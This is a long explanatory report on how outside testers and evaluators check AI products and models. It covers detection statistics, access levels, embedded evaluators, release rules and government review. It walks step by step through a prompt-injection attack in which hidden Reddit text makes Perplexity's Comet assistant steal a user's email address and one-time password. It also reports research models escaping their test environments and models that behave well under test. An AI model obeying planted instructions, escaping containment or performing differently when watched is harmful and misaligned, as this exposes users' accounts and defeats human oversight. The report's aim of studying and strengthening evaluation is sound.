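Even if all these parties behave well, the system could still run malicious code. Hess and colleagues judged it by a standard of "eventual transparency", which allows bad code to run for a time as long as someone is likely to discover it, so someone has to keep checking. The firm urged Meta to give researchers tools for running the published software on ordinary cloud services, and to set a maximum delay between logging a new version and releasing it for inspection. The new version can already be handling people's messages during that delay.

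## What outsiders must see, and what their tests miss

If the furniture shop's testers report no serious flaws, either the service is sound or they missed one. Suppose half of 100 prototypes like the shop's have a serious flaw, and testers find it 70% of the time. They will miss it in 15 prototypes, which will get clean reports along with the 50 sound ones, so 15 of the 65 clean reports (23%) will be wrong. If testers find the flaw only 30% of the time, 35 of 85 clean reports (41%) will be wrong. The value of a clean report therefore depends on the testers' detection rate, which the shop can't work out from the report.

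### Comet after its launch

The tests and repairs of Perplexity's browser Comet are unusually well documented. Trail of Bits audited Comet in April 2025 and produced five attacks that stole a user's emails. Perplexity says the audit helped it close those gaps before the launch in July. On July 25 Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported another attack. Chaikin and Sahib describe how it worked.

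1. The attacker hides instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit, behind a tag that conceals spoilers.
2. A Comet user opens the page and clicks the button for a summary.
3. The assistant reads the comment as a request from the user. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address.
4. It starts a login with that address, so Perplexity emails the user a one-time password.
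5. It opens Gmail, where the user is already signed in, and reads the password.
6. It posts the address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment, and the attacker takes over the account.

The audit and Brave's report both describe an assistant that summarises a page containing malicious instructions, follows them and reads the user's Gmail. The attack in Brave's report is worse in one respect, because the attacker doesn't need a website and can post the instructions on someone else's.

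| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Trail of Bits audits Comet |
| July | Perplexity launches Comet |
| July 25 | Brave finds the flaw and reports it |
| July 27 | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and makes a first repair |
| July 28 | Brave tests again and finds the repair incomplete |
| August 11 | Brave warns Perplexity that it will publish in about a week |
| August 13 | In Brave's final test, the flaw appears to be gone |
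| August 20 | Brave publishes, then learns from further tests that the repair is still incomplete |

Trail of Bits had demonstrated this class of flaw three months earlier, so it had not missed it. The repairs may have stopped the five attacks in its report but not similar ones, or a later change may have reintroduced the flaw. Brave's timeline records Perplexity's acknowledgement but no explanation from the company. According to Chaikin and Sahib, Comet still passed page text to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. If so, Comet lacked one of the measures Trail of Bits recommends based on its audit, which is to separate the two sources of text.

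The August 13 test is better evidence of how far to trust a clean result. Brave's researchers knew the flaw, had a working attack and had already caught one incomplete repair, but they still concluded the flaw seemed to be fixed. They had to correct that conclusion soon after publishing it. Brave competes with Perplexity and gains from showing that Comet is unsafe, though Perplexity's attempt to repair the flaw suggests the original report was accurate.

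When the furniture shop's testers return to check the fixes, they should therefore write new versions of each attack as well as repeat the old ones. If they only replay the review with the hidden sentence, they may just be testing whether a filter recognises that sentence.

### What a run of failed attacks rules out

Suppose the testers try 300 times to make the assistant email an order history and never succeed. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be nearly 1% at 95% confidence, as with the 300 clean prompts in the privacy review. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

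| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance that 100 attacks at that rate succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the middle column. People can't make 30,000 attempts in ten days, but a script can if the shop pays for the model's replies and can reliably spot successes.

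More attempts help less if they resemble one another. The 300 attempts might be ten attack ideas, each tried 30 times. The repetitions show how often those ten ideas work, but they cover only ten of the ideas an attacker could have. Even if the testers had picked the ten at random and all of them failed, up to 26% of possible ideas could still work, because at that rate ten random ideas would all fail about 5% of the time (0.74^10). Testers don't pick at random, though. Skilled testers try the most promising ideas first, which makes a clean result more reassuring than the table implies, while unskilled testers may try only what they have read about.

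Some flaws are simply present or absent, and the table doesn't apply to them. If the mail program never checks the address, the right request works every time, so one attempt is enough. Testers miss such a flaw only if none of them thinks of sending that request. A more useful question for these flaws is how many a second team would find that the first missed.

### Counting the flaws that two teams missed

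Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and making a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. The same calculation works for two security reviews of one system. If the first team finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws appear in both reports, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

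The share m / n₂ is also an estimate of the first team's detection rate, because it is the proportion of flaws found by the second team that the first team found too.

For WhatsApp's message summaries, Trail of Bits reported 28 findings and NCC Group 21, so the estimated total is 588 / m, where m is the number of findings that appear in both reports. The clearest match is the firmware version that the phone accepted without verifying it. Both reports also discuss an attacker who presents an old attestation report from another machine. With only those two matches, the estimated total would be 294, which is almost certainly too high because a line-by-line comparison would probably produce more matches.

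| Findings in both reports | Different flaws found by the two firms | Estimated total | Estimated number that neither found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 294 | 247 |
| 5 | 44 | 118 | 74 |
| 10 | 39 | 59 | 20 |
| 15 | 34 | 39 | 5 |

Even if ten findings matched, nearly half of NCC Group's list, the formula would still imply about 20 flaws that neither firm found. Trail of Bits' estimated detection rate would then be 10 / 21, or 48%, and NCC Group's would be 10 / 28, or 36%.

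Deciding what counts as a match takes judgement. Trail of Bits found a service that started even though a file had failed its check. NCC Group found that the phone continued when Cloudflare's signed proof was missing. These are the same kind of mistake in different code, so one reader might count them as a match and another might count them as two separate flaws.

The method also assumes that both teams searched the same system independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. The WhatsApp reviews met none of these assumptions. Trail of Bits excluded prompt injection, so it could not have found NCC Group's attack on group chats. It worked in February 2025, while NCC Group worked through the first half of the year, and Meta may have repaired some flaws before NCC Group looked for them. Both differences reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. But two competent firms will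 tend to find the same obvious flaws, which increases the overlap and leaves the difficult ones out of the calculation.

Findings also vary in importance. Without the informational ones, the counts fall to 16 and 17, and the formula gives 272 / m. Meta therefore could not tell from such a rough estimate how many flaws remained. But the estimate gives good reason to doubt that either report was complete, since each firm found serious problems that the other's methods were unlikely to reach.

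### How much testers need to see

More access should increase the detection rate, but discussions of access often mix up different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and the time available, then combines the first two into three levels. In that paper, "grey-box" means a partial view of the model's workings, whereas in a penetration test it usually means a login without the code.

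| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with safeguards switched off | The system instructions, the tools and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Token probabilities, some internal values, and further training on the evaluator's own data | Test methods, the filters' error rates and their thresholds | A large jump in ability |
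| AL3, white-box | All the values computed inside the model, and direct access to its filters | Full internal test reports and details of the training data | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

Testers with limited access can miss problems. A tester who has only the public product can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it. Limits on the number of requests may also prevent the tester from making enough attempts to produce a meaningful statistic. An evaluator who can see token probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly, instead of sampling tens of thousands of replies. Charnock and colleagues also cite research in which testers who could alter a model's internal values found behaviour that questioning alone had not revealed.

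Outside evaluators also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, they can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones, adapt old ones to the model or repeat a test that went wrong. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, likewise finds that the main outside evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

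This is good evidence that access affects what testers can find. It doesn't show how much more they would find at AL2 than at AL1, because Charnock and colleagues reviewed other people's work and did not compare evaluators at different levels on one model.

Developers have reasons to refuse such access. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's design. An evaluator could plan a cyberattack with a version of the model that never refuses requests, or could leak a list of weaknesses in the filters. Evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally pass know-how between them. The developer's staff also have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise, and a longer evaluation may delay the release. The model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer describe the version the public gets.

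Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with measures from other industries. Evaluators can work through an interface that never releases the model itself, or in a supervised room at the developer's office. Their accounts can expire automatically, and one employee can handle all their requests. Common standards would shorten negotiations over terms. Most of these measures are routine in other kinds of audit, so the worry about leaks is a better reason to control access than to refuse it. Some newer techniques for analysing a model without exposing it are still too slow or cumbersome for widespread use.

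Evaluators also need secrecy, because a developer that sees the test questions can train the model to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore want arrangements that protect both sides. The furniture shop's testers could leave some attacks out of the draft report and use them for the first time in the fix review.

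The shop can decide most of this itself. It owns the code, the index and the logs, so it can show them to testers in a day or two and needs only a confidentiality agreement and one engineer to answer questions. The rented model is harder, but the shop could ask its supplier what level of access outside evaluators had and for how long, since "independently tested" could mean anything from a week of questions to a month with the model's internals.

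### How far an audit can be trusted

Even with good access, an evaluator may have to take the company's word for some things. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but METR couldn't check it independently.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI assurance levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the second level, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced AI. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels, the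 higher of which would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or want to, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in recommending more audits. The scale still helps limit overstatement, because a company that advertises an audit would have to say which level the audit reached.

An audit can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. The paper recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. For the shop, a finding might read: "An outside address can't receive order details, as of version 2.3 of the mail program and with the current list of tools." If an engineer then adds a tool for sending text messages, the finding lapses and somebody has to test again.

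### Evaluators inside the company

Some evaluators think no test of a finished model can be enough. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

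Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. It gives three reasons for placing outside evaluators within the company:

- A model can do harm while only employees are using it, long before its release.
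- The danger depends partly on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm.
- Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. A deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release, as Apollo Research (2026) warned in May.

The point about timing is hard to dispute, since a test can't prevent something that has already happened. But embedded evaluators might not have caught the incident either, because OpenAI's own staff were there and did not prevent it. Apollo would also gain work from such arrangements. Still, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that evaluators on the premises can see more under tighter security. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three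 months.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, maintains that outside assessments complement internal safety work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems much better. Apollo Research concedes that outsiders can't match a developer's knowledge of its own training runs, but replies that looking for deceptive models takes a different expertise, which one outside group can build up and use at several companies. An outsider can also inspect confidential material and publish only the conclusion.

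The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about all these plans. Access becomes useful when the evaluator uses it to check a claim that could turn out to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) designs its evaluations around verifying or disproving specific claims by the developer. It adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

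OpenAI's first attempt falls well short of full access. On September 12, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the chosen organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gets access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

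The restrictions on conversations have drawn the most criticism. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employee interviews matter because "they tell you what you're missing." She added that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

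Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. That seems right on the published terms. The pilot can still reveal things that a week of questions could not. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within agreed limits.

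The furniture shop doesn't need a resident evaluator, but it can still start testing early. A tester could use one or two of the ten days to attend a design meeting three months before launch and ask what stops the mail program from writing to strangers. If nothing does, fixing that takes an afternoon at that stage.

### Who pays and who may publish

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit AI systems for the companies that make them. A tester who wants to be hired again has a reason to keep the client happy, even if nobody asks for a softer report. OpenAI says it pays a fixed fee whatever the result, which removes the direct reward for a favorable report, but a tester can still hope for another contract.

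AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes stricter rules for the leading AI companies. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. The letter would let companies remove material from public reports only temporarily and only to protect certain interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and security.

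Transluce meets some of these conditions. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. It controls what its report says and can complain directly to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full text. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter in September in a personal capacity, so it seems that even a supporter of those conditions could not obtain them all.

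Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

In return, both organisations may tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list which requests for access OpenAI approved and declined. This right is valuable because readers can then tell whether an evaluator looked and found nothing or was unable to look. But it can't replace missing evidence, and outsiders still won't know what an evaluator found in a model it isn't allowed to discuss.

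OpenAI wants time to repair flaws before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). It has a good reason, since a report on an unrepaired hole in the filters would help attackers. But without a deadline, the company could delay an embarrassing report for as long as the repair takes. A fixed period, such as the roughly four weeks Brave allowed Perplexity, would solve most of both problems.

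Some critics reject outside evaluation altogether. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluations, which people worried about extinction made their main project, have ended up helping the AI companies. One reader replied that staff move between evaluators and AI companies much as they do between financial regulators and banks. The reader considers some movement inevitable because few people have the right expertise, and asks critics to point to specific bad decisions. The reader takes more seriously the complaint that evaluators may keep quiet for fear of losing access to the models.

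An evaluator that refuses the companies' money can still attract suspicion, because it needs other funding and any large donor will have views about AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people are concerned about AI risk. Readers should know about an evaluator's possible ties to a donor, although such ties don't make its findings false.

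*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests safeguards that don't require a neutral donor. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body would check the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also calls for new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

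A furniture shop can apply some of this at little cost. Someone other than the manager responsible for the launch can choose the testers. The contract can let the testers record every access request the shop refused and send their draft report to the directors and engineers at the same time. These measures make it harder to hide a bad result, but they don't help testers find flaws.

### Planting flaws to measure the detection rate

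Much of the argument about access and independence would be easier to settle if people knew how many flaws testers find under different conditions. One way to find out is to plant flaws, as privacy reviewers already do when they insert canaries into training data. The same method works for penetration tests.

1. Before the test, two engineers who will have no contact with the testers put 20 flaws into the copy of the service. One flaw might remove the login from a function, another might leave deleted letters in the index, and a third might let an invented customer read someone else's memory notes.
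2. They write down each flaw and how to trigger it, and give the sealed list to someone outside the project.
3. The contract tells the testers that the copy contains planted flaws, but not how many or where.
4. After the draft report arrives, the person with the list counts how many of the 20 the testers found.
5. The engineers remove all 20 and test that they are gone before anyone builds the public version.

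Suppose the testers find 12 of the 20 planted flaws and nine real ones. Their detection rate is about 60%, so the service probably had about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real flaws, of which six remain. With so few planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real flaws between 11 and 25. Even that wide range is more useful to the shop than a statement that the testers were thorough.

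The result also depends on how realistic the planted flaws are. Engineers tend to plant mistakes they already understand, and testers may find these more easily than a strange interaction between a document, the model and a tool. Copying flaws from earlier reports on other companies' services would help, as would counting the results for each layer separately. If testers found 90% of the planted flaws in logins but only 20% of those in the retrieval store, the shop would know to spend its next two days of testing on the retrieval store.

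Comparing access levels would need a larger experiment. An accreditation body could give several teams the same service with the same planted flaws, then randomly choose which teams receive the code and which see only what a customer sees. The experiment would need about 40 independent results in each group to distinguish a 50% detection rate from an 80% rate with reasonable reliability. No furniture shop could afford this, but a government institute or an insurer could pool the results of many smaller tests.

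AI developers could run a similar trial on the model itself. They could train one copy to hide a particular behaviour, such as deceiving users about refunds, and give it and a normal copy to evaluators who don't know which is which. The normal copy is needed because an evaluator who flags every model would otherwise get a perfect score. If evaluators with white-box access identify the altered copy far more often than those who can only ask questions, developers would have to weigh their worries about leaks against the accuracy they lose by restricting access. If both groups do equally well, the case for deeper access would be weaker, at least for that kind of behaviour.

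When a flaw comes to light after launch, the company can also check whether the tested version contained it, whether it was within the agreed scope and whether the testers tried anything similar. The flaw counts against the testers if it was present and in scope, but not if a later update introduced it. Perplexity could answer these questions about the attack that Brave reported. If companies routinely published such answers, buyers could compare testing firms by what they had missed.

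## Whether findings should decide the release

Even if the testers find every serious flaw in the furniture shop's assistant, the shop might launch it without fixing them, and the testing would protect nobody. Some people think a developer should have to fix serious flaws before release. Others think the developer should treat the test report as advice and make its own decision. For the most capable models, some would also give the results to a government that can delay or block the release.

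### From a finding to a decision

If testers find that a hidden sentence in a product review makes the assistant email a customer's order history to a stranger, the shop could respond in six steps.

1. An engineer repeats the attack from the testers' notes, on the version they tested.
2. The engineer and the testers agree on a severity rating.
3. The shop gives the finding an owner, a person with the authority to change the faulty part, and sets a deadline.
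4. The owner repairs the flaw. Here, the mail program starts refusing any address that isn't on the customer's account.
5. The testers carry out a fix review, in which they try the old attack and new versions of it.
6. Someone decides whether to release the assistant, knowing which findings are still open.

The shop can launch as planned or delay. It can also limit the launch, for example by admitting only 500 customers, or by switching off the email tool and having customers download their return labels from the website. Or it can accept the risk, which means a named person records the decision to launch without fixing the flaw. The record should give the reason, describe what will limit the damage and set an expiry date, because otherwise a flaw accepted for the first month may still be there three years later.

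After a fix review, Trail of Bits marks each finding as resolved, partially resolved or unresolved, while NCC Group uses "Fixed", "Not Fixed" and "Risk Accepted". "Risk Accepted" means that the company chose to leave the flaw. "Unresolved" describes only the software, so the company may have refused the repair, postponed it or forgotten about it. The shop can ask its testers to record both the state of each flaw and the shop's decision about it.

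Repairs also take time. Trail of Bits gave Meta its draft report on WhatsApp's message summaries on March 4, 2025, and finished the second of two rounds of repair checks 80 days later, on May 23. The furniture shop has left four weeks between its test and its launch, which is enough to add an address check but probably not to redesign the retrieval store.

### Flaws that work only sometimes

Most severity ratings combine the harm an attack would do with the difficulty of carrying it out. This works for the mail program's missing address check, which an attacker can exploit every time. But the hidden sentence might fool the model in only one conversation out of 200, so a tester used to ordinary software could call it hard to exploit and rate it low.

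But the attacker has to post the review only once, and every customer who asks about the table then sets off another attempt. At a 0.5% success rate, the shop should expect about five leaks over 1,000 conversations, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99%. If somebody had to type the attack by hand into an account that locks after three tries, the chance would be about 1.5%. The rating should therefore account for the harm from one success, the success rate, and the number of attempts an attacker can make before someone notices. The rating can also become wrong without any change to the shop's own code, because an update to the rented model might raise the success rate from 0.5% to 5%.

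Attacks that work only some of the time also make it harder to confirm reports and review fixes. If an attack works one time in 20, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report as a mistake. A tester who tries it ten times during the fix review could likewise conclude that a repair worked when it did nothing. If the flaw is unchanged, it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

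Some repairs only make an attack succeed less often, so "resolved" needs a numerical threshold, such as no more than one success in 1,000 attempts across 20 versions of the attack. The address check needs no such threshold because it stops the email whatever the model does, and the testers can confirm it with a handful of requests.

### Meta's repairs under three release rules

The two reviews of WhatsApp's message summaries show which findings the client fixed, information that companies rarely publish. This table combines the results from Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits and from Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group.

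| Rating | Trail of Bits: resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved | NCC Group: fixed | Not fixed | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Meta fully repaired 57% of the first firm's findings and 76% of the second's. Whether that was enough to launch depends on the rule.

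| Rule for release | Result from Trail of Bits' findings | Result from NCC Group's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Repair every finding | Blocked by 12 findings | Blocked by five |
| Repair every finding with a medium or high rating | Blocked by two | Release |
| Repair each finding or accept it in writing | Release, if someone signs for 12 findings | Release, if someone signs for the one that is neither fixed nor accepted |

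The strictest rule blocks the launch under both reports, but mostly over minor points. Seven of Trail of Bits' 12 open findings are informational and three are low-severity. A company that had to close all 12 would spend time on small improvements that it could have spent on the two high-severity flaws.

Under the second rule, the same service fails one review and passes the other, partly because the firms looked at different things and partly because NCC Group's scale gives lower ratings to damaging but difficult attacks. A company bound by this rule would have a reason to hire the firm whose scale produces fewer high ratings. The rule also treats "partly resolved" as a failure regardless of what remains, which could be a small gap or the most dangerous part of the flaw.

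The third rule lets the service launch with unresolved findings, provided somebody signs for them. It comes closest to what happened, since both reports include Meta's written responses to the findings Meta left open. Its weakness is that a manager could sign for any flaw, including one that exposes every user's messages.

Meta's record is fairly good evidence that a company may act on advice. It fully fixed ten of the 12 high- and medium-severity problems that Trail of Bits found and all three medium-severity ones that NCC Group found, though no outside body forced it to. But Meta had made public promises about privacy and published both reports, so ignoring a serious flaw would have been embarrassing. A company that expects nobody to read its report has less reason to fix the problems in it.

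Neither report could certify the released service. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the launch code might differ from the code they examined, and Hess and colleagues recommend further reviews as development continues. The shop should therefore apply its release rule to the final version of its assistant rather than the version the testers saw.

### How companies respond to published findings

Companies' responses to past findings can help show whether advice is enough. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines these responses for the most capable AI models. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer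 that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.

The study classed 179 of the 211 findings as significant risks. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, with binding action in only one case.

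Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of significant risks recorded as having no response, because the study counts a response only if the company published it and explicitly connected it to the finding. A developer that quietly trained its next model to refuse a dangerous request would count as having done nothing. The figure is stronger evidence of poor accountability than of inaction. If a company doesn't say what it changed, the evaluator can't do a fix review, and customers such as the furniture shop can't tell whether the problem still affects the model they rent.

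Companies also make few firm promises in advance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of known methods.

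In the approach behind these criteria, a company sets two thresholds before it tests. If measured danger passes the first, measured protection must reach the second, or the company pauses development or release. The shop could write a small version of this rule. If the assistant can send email, its email tool must stay off if any of 3,000 hostile documents causes it to email an outside address.

Most of the published frameworks are much vaguer. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto a launch. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some measured their risk against competitors' risk, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards.

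Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend partly on judgement and measure only what companies have written down. A company might make careful decisions under a vague policy or ignore a detailed one. The wording still matters because the law increasingly relies on it. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise only to "consider" a pause, so the law may encourage vague language.

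Companies can also weaken written commitments after making them. Stelling and colleagues found cases where revisions made a framework less specific without a clear justification. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a later outside review reached a similar conclusion about some safety protocols. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), one sceptical writer expects evaluation results to have little practical effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. This is a prediction, not a measurement, but vague frameworks make it harder to refute.

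### Who receives the report

A developer can more easily disregard a report that nobody else has seen. GovAI warns about exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw its consent to publication. These clauses may persuade more companies to take part, but they can leave the public knowing only that a review took place. As a counterexample, GovAI cites the *Frontier Risk Report* by the evaluator METR. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for the report and did not require their approval before publication.

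*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a more formal arrangement for organisations that would verify AI systems under official oversight. Both the company and the oversight body would get the full report, including the confidential parts, so the company could not falsely claim to have passed or hide what it had failed to fix. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limits.

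A business that uses someone else's model would learn how the model performs in its own setting, without seeing the developer's trade secrets. At present, the furniture shop might learn that outsiders tested its supplier's model, but not that the model often obeys instructions hidden in product reviews.

### Launches that companies delayed or changed

Several well-known launches did change because of security or privacy concerns, although for different reasons.

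In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would take frequent pictures of the user's screen and make them searchable with AI. Before its release, independent security researchers showed that other software running in the user's account could read the stored text. Microsoft turned Recall off by default and added encryption and a sign-in check. Then, a few days before the planned June launch, it delayed the feature for further testing, and general release followed in April 2025. The researchers had no power to stop the launch, but their findings were public and easy to demonstrate.

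Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not received enough information, including a data protection impact assessment. Bard launched in the EU a month later, after Google had given users more information and more control over their data. A company could therefore pass every penetration test and still have to delay a release because it hadn't given a regulator enough information.

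Anthropic has restricted releases on its own initiative. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in software. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) notes that the company considered the model too dangerous for public release. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

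None of these changes followed from a binding clause in a contract with hired testers. That doesn't show such clauses are useless, because a company that delays a product over a confidential report has little reason to tell anyone. Delays caused by private findings are therefore probably more common, relative to those caused by publicity and regulators, than the known cases suggest.

### Executive Order 14409

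In 2026 the US government became involved in release decisions too. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It deals with what AI models can do in cyberattacks and tells several agencies to set up a review.

1. The agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a threshold for concern.
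2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

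The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Each step is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the definition covers too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

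The order doesn't explain what happens if the government and the developer disagree. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the developer could apparently release the model anyway, but might then face legal and financial retaliation. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, and Trump rejected it over concerns that it would hold back innovation.

### Whether the order amounts to licensing

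On June 12, ten days after the signing and before the new tests existed, the Commerce Department used a different power to tell Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned the department of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The department acted within days of the warning but explained its reasons only vaguely.

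On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public, at the government's request. The same day, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, Anthropic said the department had cleared it to offer Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

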